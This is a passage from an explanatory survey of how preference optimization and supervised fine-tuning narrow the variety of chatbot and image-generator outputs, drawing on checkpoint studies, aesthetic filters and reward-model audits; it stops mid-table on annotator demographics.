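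This estimate of α may also overstate the effect on long answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but their formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The two are the same only for one-token answers. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token-average would raise the starting probabilities to a power of about 1.06 at β = 0.1, not 6.7. The bias could still matter. If two equally good answers differed by 0.5 in average log-probability, it would multiply the odds of the more typical one by about 17. But the 92/8 example describes very short answers much better than essays.

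It's also unclear whether the bias grows when AI models replace human raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small model families through post-training and had every version pick the better story from pairs of short stories. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but it raised their preference for the more predictable story in a pair by less than one percentage point. The data can't rule out an increase of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. This doesn't contradict the finding about human raters, but it counts against a simple feedback loop in which each generation of AI judges likes predictable fiction more than the last. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared.

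### What wins when there are more than two tastes?

The majority's choice wins when there are two styles, but with three or more, the winner can be one that most raters wouldn't choose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair of answers equally often.

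Suppose 60 of 100 raters like the pickpocket metaphor best, the river second and the sculptor third. The other 40 like the river best, the sculptor second and the pickpocket third. The pickpocket wins 60% of the votes against each rival. The river wins 40% against the pickpocket and 100% against the sculptor, for an average of 70%. The river therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the pickpocket. Optimization at a low β would then make nearly every answer use the river metaphor. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda counting, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head.

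Pooling can thus favor a safe second choice over a style that divides people. This fits the common complaint that AI prose is inoffensive and dull, though nobody has shown that Borda counting is the reason.

A bigger problem is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose these high-income users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because 80% of users prefer that.

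More data of the same kind can't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Pooling does recover it in some cases, such as when the differences between raters act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can also keep a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

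They also tested pooling on real data, using a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers had reward models compare a safe answer with a harmful one for each of a set of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness choices did so 52.4% of the time. The model trained on both sets did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that neither group of raters had expressed.

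The comparison with voting has limits, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a generator can write endlessly many answers and changes during training. In practice, raters also compare answers that some model has already written, so they may seldom get to choose a style that the model rarely produces.

### Doesn't the penalty keep every answer possible?

Some researchers see the KL penalty as protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimum with the penalty does too. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this optimum is what a Bayesian would get by treating the starting model as a prior belief and the rewards as evidence. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the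 highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie.

These results are correct and rest on the same formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use. The two sides disagree about what counts as collapse. In the table's 80/20 case with β = 0.1, the minority style remains possible but appears in about one in a million answers, too rarely for an ordinary user to see it. In Bayesian terms, a β of 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times, which leads to overconfidence.

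### When is a narrow output what people want?

A stronger objection is that narrowing is often useful. If 60% of raters pick the right answer to a factual question, the model should give that answer every time, not 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that overweighting the majority can remove random error. In the Anthropic dataset, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of this may be noise. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium math problems, while more varied sampling helped mainly on hard problems where the model had many attempts.

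Suppose 60% of users like plain prose, 40% like ornate prose, and the model can't tell who is asking. If it always writes plainly, 60% of its responses will suit the user. If it instead writes plainly 60% of the time and ornately 40% of the time, only 52% will (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who wants as many responses as possible to suit the user therefore has good reason to serve the majority taste every time.

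But the same people lose out every time. At 98% plain prose, someone who likes ornate prose gets it about once in 59 requests. Errors in the ratings should cancel out, but a liking for ornate prose isn't an error. The reward model can't distinguish the two, because a 60/40 split looks the same whether it comes from careless raters or from two groups with firm but different tastes. Learning each user's taste would serve both groups better than either policy.

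### How much depends on β?

The results of the worked examples depend on the assumed rewards and β. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two developers who both report β = 0.1 may therefore get very different amounts of narrowing if their reward models use different scales. If raters are evenly divided or the reward model scores two styles almost equally, even a fairly low β leaves both in use.

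β isn't always fixed, either. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to meet a target divergence. A target limits how far the model can move overall but doesn't stop it from dropping a particular style. Removing one of two equally common styles adds only 0.69 nats of divergence, and whether the model does so depends on how much reward it could gain from other changes.

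All these formulas also describe the end point of training run to completion. Developers often stop earlier, and one commenter on the Bayesian post notes that, with so little optimization, a well-tuned training method can work without an explicit KL penalty. The formulas show that preference optimization can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform output. Measuring how much of the narrowing in real models comes from preference optimization requires comparing the same model before and after each stage of training.

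## At which stage of training is the variety lost?

To compare a model before and after each stage of training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. The companies behind the best-known chatbots rarely publish these, so much of the evidence comes from the Olmo family of models and Tülu 3, two open projects of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1.

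Both projects train with SFT first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage rewards the model when its answer passes a check, such as matching the known solution to a math problem, so taste has little influence on this stage.

### The three routes of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion parameters. All of them come from one base model, by three training routes. The Think models learn to reason at length before they answer, and their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data draw on more sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero models are trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base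 model, without SFT or DPO.

Each checkpoint generated 16 answers to every prompt, across 15 tasks ranging from math problems to short stories. The table shows how much the average embedding distance between the 16 answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
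| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety on both of the longer routes. The table understates DPO's effect, because DPO came after SFT and had less variety left to remove. DPO removed about 11% of the remaining variety in the Think model and about 37% in the Instruct model.

The Think figure also reveals almost nothing about human taste. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes another model trained on Olmo's Think pairs, explains that each pair contains one answer from a large Qwen model and one from a much smaller Qwen model. The training always favors the larger model's answer, and no rater chooses between them. The Instruct data add some pairs that a GPT model judged, and these reflect that model's taste and, at most indirectly, human taste.

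The two routes are also not independent. Instruct training began with the Think model after SFT, when it had already lost 62% of its variety. Further SFT on the broader data then restored a median of 40% of the loss. We therefore don't know how much variety the base model would have lost if it had been trained directly on the Instruct data.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model much. But these models were rewarded mainly for being correct rather than for pleasing anyone, and they also learned less. They solved between 50% and 61% of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On story prompts they kept about all of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Some of the variety they kept may reflect how little training had changed them.

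### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

Base models make many different mistakes, so removing wrong answers lowers measured variety, though few users would miss the errors. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks on which a program can check the answers. They measured the average distance between answers, first for all 16 and then for only the correct ones. If the correct answers have also moved closer together, training has narrowed the range of good answers, but if only the overall distance has fallen, training has mostly removed errors.

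The share of the fall in variety that remained among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was about 83% on a test of following precise instructions, such as a required format. It was 57% to 64% on math problems, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests.

This method needs answers that are right or wrong, so it leaves out the tasks most relevant to taste. On story prompts, Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of the base model's variety, while the AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. They may well be better than the base model for readers who want one good story, but worse for readers who want ten different ones.

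The fall was steeper on PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and contested topics, where the Think model lost 78%, though this doesn't mean 78% of the viewpoints disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. By this measure, the Think model's PRISM answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, whereas the Instruct model's did not. The contradictions could come from a real range of opinions or from incoherence, and the classifier can't tell which. To find out, people would have to read the answers and record the position each one takes.

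### Favorites the base model already had

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the base model already contains the answers that SFT favors. They gave the 100 Infinity-Chat queries from the Hivemind study to four Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models after each stage of post-training. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most queries, and the later stages raised it only modestly. The queries with the most uniform answers after SFT also tended to have the most uniform answers at the end of post-training.

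This comparison leaves out base models because they don't follow instructions well enough to answer the same queries. It therefore shows that little changed after SFT, but not how much changed during SFT. A similarity of 0.7 also isn't unusually high, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a median just above that for pairs of answers with different ideas.

Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors are more informative. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small and mostly human-written SFT dataset, plus 30 metaphors. None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the researchers expected for those topics. After training, the model still had a clear favorite image for every topic except hope, and it can't have copied those favorites from the metaphors in its SFT data.

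They then added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up food metaphors, which it had never produced for these topics. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

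Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can amplify a favorite but can't introduce one is too strong. In their next test, the model started to use the implausible time metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. The repetitions made up at most 0.7% of a very small dataset. A production dataset has millions of examples, and a stock phrase could appear in thousands of them. Nobody has tested whether the number of repetitions or their share of the data matters more.

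Base models can also converge without any further training. The Llama base model completed a sentence about time with varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. When Fortier and colleagues added the words "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, 87% of its completions compared time to a river. With the same words added, 85% of the Olmo 3 base model's completions and 76% of the Qwen3 base model's compared time to a thief.

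One possible explanation is that a base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and a helpful assistant is a conventional kind. Another is that these models learned from recent web text, which includes a good deal of chatbot writing, so the opening may have prompted them to imitate chatbots' metaphors as well as their general manner. In that case, some of the preferences used to train earlier chatbots would have entered these models through pretraining. Running the same test on a base model whose training data end before chatbots became popular would help distinguish these explanations.

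Random choices show a similar pattern. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) worded simple tasks, such as picking a random digit, in 100 different ways. The base models' answers depended on the wording, with one version producing mostly 7 and another mostly 1. After SFT, every wording led to roughly the same distribution of answers, which closely matched the one the base model had given for a particular wording. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly moved more probability onto the answers that were already most common. The pattern was less clear when the task allowed any number from 1 to 500. Peter West is an author of both this paper and the metaphor study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

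Parikh's one-word census provides separate support. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers across models and checked which one each base model gave the highest probability. It was the single most common answer in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the larger Olmo model, Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT. However, the model gave the most common answer 23% of the time before SFT, 54% after it, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. Part of the increase after SFT comes from learning to answer the question at all.

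In the models these studies cover, many of the favorites were already present before SFT, and SFT made the models use them far more consistently. It is therefore hard to attribute the favorites to preference optimization.

### The case against DPO

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) instead traces the loss to preference optimization, and later papers cite it for this conclusion. Liu had models answer 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ten times each. Liu grouped answers that shared enough letter sequences and counted a question as collapsed if all ten answers fell into one group.

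The main evidence comes from Zephyr, a chatbot built on the Mistral 7B base model. No questions collapsed for the base model, three (1.5%) did after SFT and eight (4%) did after DPO. Liu infers from these small counts that DPO is the cause and SFT is not. But the average number of groups per question, which uses all the data, fell from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and then to 8.01 at DPO. By that measure, the two stages reduced variety about equally.

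When Liu repeated the test on Tülu 3, the average fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT and then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning, so the final model was about as varied as its base. Another of Liu's measurements fits the original claim better. The model's average uncertainty about the next token fell by 0.12 nats at SFT and by 0.28 at DPO, although less uncertainty about each token doesn't necessarily mean fewer ideas.

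Alibaba's Qwen3-14B lost the most variety in Liu's data, falling from 9.26 groups per question as a base model to 3.58 as a finished assistant. Alibaba hasn't released a checkpoint from after SFT, so we can't tell which stage caused the loss. Answer length also matters. Most of these tests cut answers off at 40 tokens, and in a smaller test on 50 questions, the share that collapsed fell from 32% to 8% when Liu allowed 200 tokens.

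Zephyr and Tülu 3 both used DPO with β = 0.1. At that setting, the theory predicts that a 60/40 split will become about 98/2, but neither model changed nearly that much. One reason may be that Zephyr's DPO was short, with a single pass through about 60,000 pairs at a very low learning rate. The responses in real pairs also differ in accuracy, length and much else besides style. The theory may still be right about the direction of the pressure, but its worked examples poorly predict the effect of a short round of DPO.

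Commercial developers may optimize for preferences much more heavily than these open projects do, using larger reward models and repeated rounds of user feedback. If so, preference optimization could contribute more to the loss of variety in the chatbots most people use than in the models researchers can examine at each stage of training.

### Do preferences enter by imitation?

The two positions might be compatible if SFT itself passes on preferences. Developers often use other models to write SFT examples, and many of those models have already been through preference optimization. A new model trained on these examples could pick up the tastes of the earlier models' raters before its own preference training begins. Researchers comparing checkpoints would then attribute the loss of variety to SFT, even though it began with the earlier models' preference optimization.

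Some evidence fits this account. Olmo 3 got its SFT data largely from other companies' finished models, and it lost the most variety when only two such models were used. Other evidence suggests that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model. Skobelev and colleagues compared how often two answers from the same model match with how often two people's answers match. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four chat models they tested started with typical match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate. After SFT on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human rate.

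On programming problems, two Qwen models initially produced more varied solutions than human programmers did, and SFT on human solutions reduced that variety. SFT can therefore either raise or lower a model's variety toward that of its training data, so if a model is much less varied than people after a large SFT stage, the training examples are a plausible cause.

Parikh traced one favorite answer to a possible source of this kind. When prompted to pick a word, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but after SFT it did so 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those examples involve an invented software tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. The link is only a correlation, since Parikh hasn't retrained the model without those examples. DPO then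 cut the word's share to 7% and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%, so the later stages can weaken a habit as well as strengthen it.

Other results count against imitation as the main explanation:

- In the LIMA experiment, the model settled on its favorite metaphors without seeing them in the SFT metaphors. Parikh's base models likewise favored the usual answers before any SFT.
- OpenAI had trained the GPT models behind much of the Instruct data on human preferences, yet SFT on that data restored some of Olmo's variety. The number of different sources may matter more than whether those sources were preference-tuned. Two writers would make a narrow dataset even if nobody had ever rated their work.
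- DeepSeek made two very different chatbots from the same base model, V3. In the census, V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. Both have model-written reasoning in their training history, so such data don't always make a model narrow.

To test this directly, researchers could have one teacher model answer the same prompts before and after its own preference optimization, then train a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. Any extra narrowing in the copy trained on the later answers would have come from the teacher's raters. None of these studies ran that test, so inherited preferences remain a plausible contributor of unknown size.

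### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI has described one case in which a reward did create a habit, and imitation probably helped spread it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" rose 52%.

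The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. The reward for this personality accidentally gave especially high scores to creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as common per response as in the other settings.

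The habit also reached users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in training. Rewarded answers contained the creatures, so the model mentioned them more often, and some of its answers then became SFT examples, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

In this case, a preference entered through a reward and then spread by imitation, as the reconciliation requires. But the reward was used to train one deliberately odd personality and did not come from the pooled choices of many raters. OpenAI could also find the cause because goblins are conspicuous, and a common metaphor, such as time as a river, would attract much less attention.

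## Do image generators converge on one look, and who chose it?

A taste in pictures is probably easier to trace back to the people who held it than a taste in metaphors, because several of the tools are public. Most image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the request remains. Taste enters their training at two points. Before training, developers may use an aesthetic filter to select attractive images from the billions on the web. Afterwards, they may tune the generator to make images that get high marks from a preference scorer, a reward model for pictures.

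### From a photography contest to Stable Diffusion

The best-documented filter is the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which rates how attractive an image is on a scale of 1 to 10. LAION is a nonprofit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021 to build open datasets. Its LAION-5B collection lists 5.86 billion captioned images from the web, each rated by the predictor. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its generator, Stable Diffusion, on images selected with the predictor. Researchers often use the images that scored at least 6.5 to fine-tune other generators.

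Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the predictor's own training data to three groups of raters.

| Dataset | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of DPChallenge, an English-language photography contest site, up to 2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
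| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

At most 312 people therefore rated 40% of the images, and most of those images received a single rating. In the Simulacra dataset, the 50 most active raters supplied 87% of the ratings. Its documentation warns that they were largely Western and mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts. The contest photographers probably also lived mainly in Western countries, but Taylor and colleagues infer this from the site's language and who had internet access at the time.

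Schuhmann built the predictor alone and chose its design and mix of data by looking at the results. But other people supplied the ratings, so Taylor and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it follows one man's taste. Still, the predictor learned only each image's average rating, which discarded useful information about how much voters disagreed. The AVA paper had found that the photographs voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional.

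Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on two art collections to see what it scores highly. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored at least 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Islamic, Egyptian, Greek or Roman work reached that score. In the second collection, which is mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, scored at least 6.5, but only one of 762 works by Picasso did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

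These results depend on a strict cutoff. The median score was 4.56 for Islamic art and 4.94 for abstract painting, so at least half the images in each group would have passed the 4.5 cutoff for the largest set, but most of the Greek and Roman images would have failed it. Many museum images show three-dimensional objects, so a low score may reflect the medium as much as the culture.

Among the highest-scoring images in LAION's own data, captions that mention women are overrepresented and captions that mention men are underrepresented. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) reports that the image-tool company Krea found a similar bias toward women, and also toward blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

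The audit shows what the filter selects, but not how much that selection changes a generator's pictures. Measuring that would require training the same generator with and without the filter. It is also hard to tell how many current generators the filter has influenced, because developers now disclose much less about their training data.

### What preference scorers reward

Developers usually build a preference scorer from a model trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP or BLIP. They collect people's choices between images made for the same request, then train the model to score the preferred image higher.

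*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) describes how the instructions to raters vary between reward models. PickScore learned from people who saw two images and clicked the one they personally preferred. Raters for the Human Preference Score (HPS) ranked four images by a mix of personal taste, image quality and fit to the request. ImageReward's raters also ranked four, but their instructions stressed fit, fidelity and harmlessness.

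Some developers remove disagreement before training starts. For HPSv3, a recent version of HPS, raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers kept only pairs on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. About 89% of the raters were aged 18 to 40. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering pairs this way discards the ones in which unconventional tastes would appear. If so, the filtering can remove minority tastes before optimization begins.

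Developers use the finished scorer much as they use a reward model in RLHF for text. It scores several images per request in each round of tuning, as *SPROUT* (2026) describes. Developers can also use DPO. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 open-weight generators on a leading public leaderboard in August 2026. They found that 10 had undergone some preference tuning and three had not, while the documentation didn't make clear whether the other five had.

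The LAION predictor can serve as a reward as well as a filter, so the same taste can enter a model twice. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses it as a reward, alongside a version of HPS.

Face rankings show how a rater's bias can reach a generator. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the real faces they found more attractive above the others, even when asked only about image quality, and the tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. They rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

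The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores from PickScore, two versions of HPS and a fourth scorer, between 0.49 and 0.68. Its correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions put the least weight on personal taste. When the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS and a face generator on PickScore, predicted attractiveness rose in both, and the faces became younger and more often female.

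Even an explicit request may not prevent the effect. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPS to adjust its starting noise. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Variety before and after tuning

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested diversity most directly, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned FLUX.1 Dev, a generator from Black Forest Labs, on HPS with four reinforcement learning methods. They gave each version 3,200 requests that called for particular kinds of faces, artistic styles, layouts or lighting and color. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean more variety.

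| Version | HPS score | Style coverage | Variety of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised the HPS score most also reduced variety most. Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by about 75% and DanceGRPO by 27%. The requests named the styles, so the generator became worse at producing a look the user had asked for. That is more serious than a narrow default, which a user could avoid by asking for something else.

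But tuning on a preference scorer doesn't have to narrow a generator. D²-Align, Chen and colleagues' method, first corrects for the scorer's biases, and it raised both the HPS score and style coverage. SRPO also raised style coverage, though its HPS score fell and its tones became less varied. Chen and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method, so an independent replication would help. Guo and colleagues think the starting model, FLUX.1 Dev, had probably already been through aesthetic alignment.

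*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how much images made from the same prompt varied. Ordinary DPO preserved less variety throughout training than a modified version that restrains some changes more than others, and the gap grew over time. The training method therefore affects how much variety remains, even when the goal is to satisfy the same kind of preference.

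### Attractive images and typical images

A scorer can also favor what is typical over what is correct. To test this, Roy, Bhatia and Eger built 45,400 pairs of generated images for *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026). One request was for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The correct and incorrect images had almost identical measured visual quality.

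The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the correct image, from a sample of 900. The third group of pairs tests common associations with religion, nationality and sexual orientation. Guessing would give about 0.50.

| Judge | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| PickScore | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| HPSv2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
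| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The bias was probably already present in the image–caption models from which developers build the scorers, since CLIP does as badly as PickScore and HPSv2 without any training on people's preferences. Raters may still favor typical images, as there is evidence that they favor typical text. The human result doesn't rule this out, because Roy and colleagues asked people which image matched the request, not which one they liked.

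Preference training does seem to have added the bias toward conventional beauty. Mannering and colleagues found no special link between attractiveness and CLIP's scores. Guo and colleagues made pairs of images, one from each of 300 ordinary requests and one from a rewritten version that asked for features such as harsh lighting, clashing colors or negative emotions. Given the rewritten request, CLIP picked the better match 91% of the time and BLIP 97%, but HPSv3 only 38%. A large language model determined which image was the better match, and its judgments agreed well with human ones.

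Emotion is a simpler example. When the request called for anger, HPSv3 scored an angry face above an otherwise similar happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. A version of FLUX tuned partly on HPS reliably produced happy faces but usually failed to produce angry, fearful or sad ones.

Human preferences are only one source of a common look, and their influence varies with the raters and instructions, and among automated judges. *AesBiasBench* (2025) tested 19 language models on judging pictures, and 17 matched women's aesthetic preferences more closely than men's.

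### A loop with no raters

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) studied convergence without collecting anyone's preferences. They connected Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a short text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this 100 times.

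The researchers ran each of 100 starting texts, chosen to be as different as possible, at seven levels of randomness in LLaVA's wording, for a total of 700 runs. One run began with a text about a prime minister studying strategy documents during a peace negotiation. Its pictures moved from a figure in front of a newspaper to people reading in a library, then to increasingly grand libraries, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red.

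The size of the change from one description to the next leveled off after about 20 cycles. By the end, many runs had arrived at similar scenes, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music". They grouped the final descriptions into 12 motifs, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. More randomness made successive descriptions differ more but did not prevent convergence.

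The count of 12 motifs is less precise than it sounds. It came from a clustering method that always divides the data into groups, and a rule of thumb for choosing how many. Analyzing each level of randomness separately gave between 14 and 20 groups. Some motifs are also broad, such as sports and action, or domestic scenes and food.

Both models stay fixed throughout the loop, nobody rates the images, and no scorer selects among them. The experiment therefore shows convergence but does not show that preference optimization caused it. Filters or tuning may have influenced the models beforehand, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate their effects from those of the original training data.

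A follow-up with four image generators and four captioning models suggests that the captioning model has more effect than the generator on how much descriptions change from step to step. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in that change, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%. One of the generators was Playground v2 Aesthetic, so a generator built for attractive images made little difference to the rate of change. This analysis did not test which scenes the runs ended on.

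The instructions may also have contributed. Hintze and colleagues told LLaVA to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms", which could favor storms and cathedrals over ordinary rooms. In *Patterns that Connect*, the artist Leon-Etienne Kühr describes a similar loop whose runs often ended with "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink". Different models and instructions can evidently lead to very different generic images.

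Hintze attributes much of the convergence to what people photograph, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. In longer runs of up to 1,000 cycles, the images sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif after several hundred.

Press coverage went much further than the study. Fortune published an essay about it as *Visual elevator music* (2026), and The News Minute ran the same essay under the headline *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation*. The study did not measure whether human culture had changed, and people rarely use generators in a closed loop of 100 steps.

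### Evidence against a single look

Some developers aim for a different style. Krea argues that tuning on everyone's combined preferences produces a poor compromise, so it tuned a version of FLUX to its own team's taste. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the result "opinionated" and reports that it matches closed competitors in human preference tests, which suggests that a distinctive look can still be popular.

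Guo and colleagues' tests support the claim that products differ. On their measure of how strongly a face showed the requested anger, DanceFlux, the FLUX version tuned partly on HPS, scored 0.27, FLUX.1 Krea scored 0.65 and Google's Nano Banana scored 0.84. When they asked for deliberately unconventional images, DanceFlux failed to get closer to the request about 64% of the time. Nano Banana changed its images far more, while still producing conventionally attractive pictures for ordinary requests. This is evidence against the idea that a generator must give up unusual styles to make pictures most people like.

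A generator whose usual outputs look alike can still produce varied images. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) obtained more varied sets of images from generators without retraining them, by searching for better starting noise. Ordinary users don't have this option unless a product offers it.

Personal style settings could give each user a different default. Guo and colleagues describe one method that trains a small add-on to the generator for each user, and another that lets users adjust brightness, detail and realism. They note that the first has not been tested at large scale and leaves out deliberately degraded images, while the second covers only a few attributes. A useful trial would give many people such settings and compare their pictures over several months. If most people chose similar settings, personalization would add little variety.

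## Whose preferences do language models learn?

Researchers could trace part of the taste in image generators to a few hundred people because LAION published its ratings. Developers of language models draw on more sources and publish less about them. They hire annotators, collect votes from volunteers, gather feedback from their users, use AI models as judges, and write rules for what makes a good answer.

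### Hired annotators

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and acknowledges that they did not represent everyone the model would affect.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Some models trained on human feedback leaned further toward the views of liberal and well-educated Americans than base models did. The models' answers poorly matched those of people over 65 and widowed people. The opinions of the contractors who gave the feedback could have caused the shift, but so could example answers or written guidelines.

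Later collections are larger, and some record more about the annotators.

| Collection | Annotators | Judgments | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
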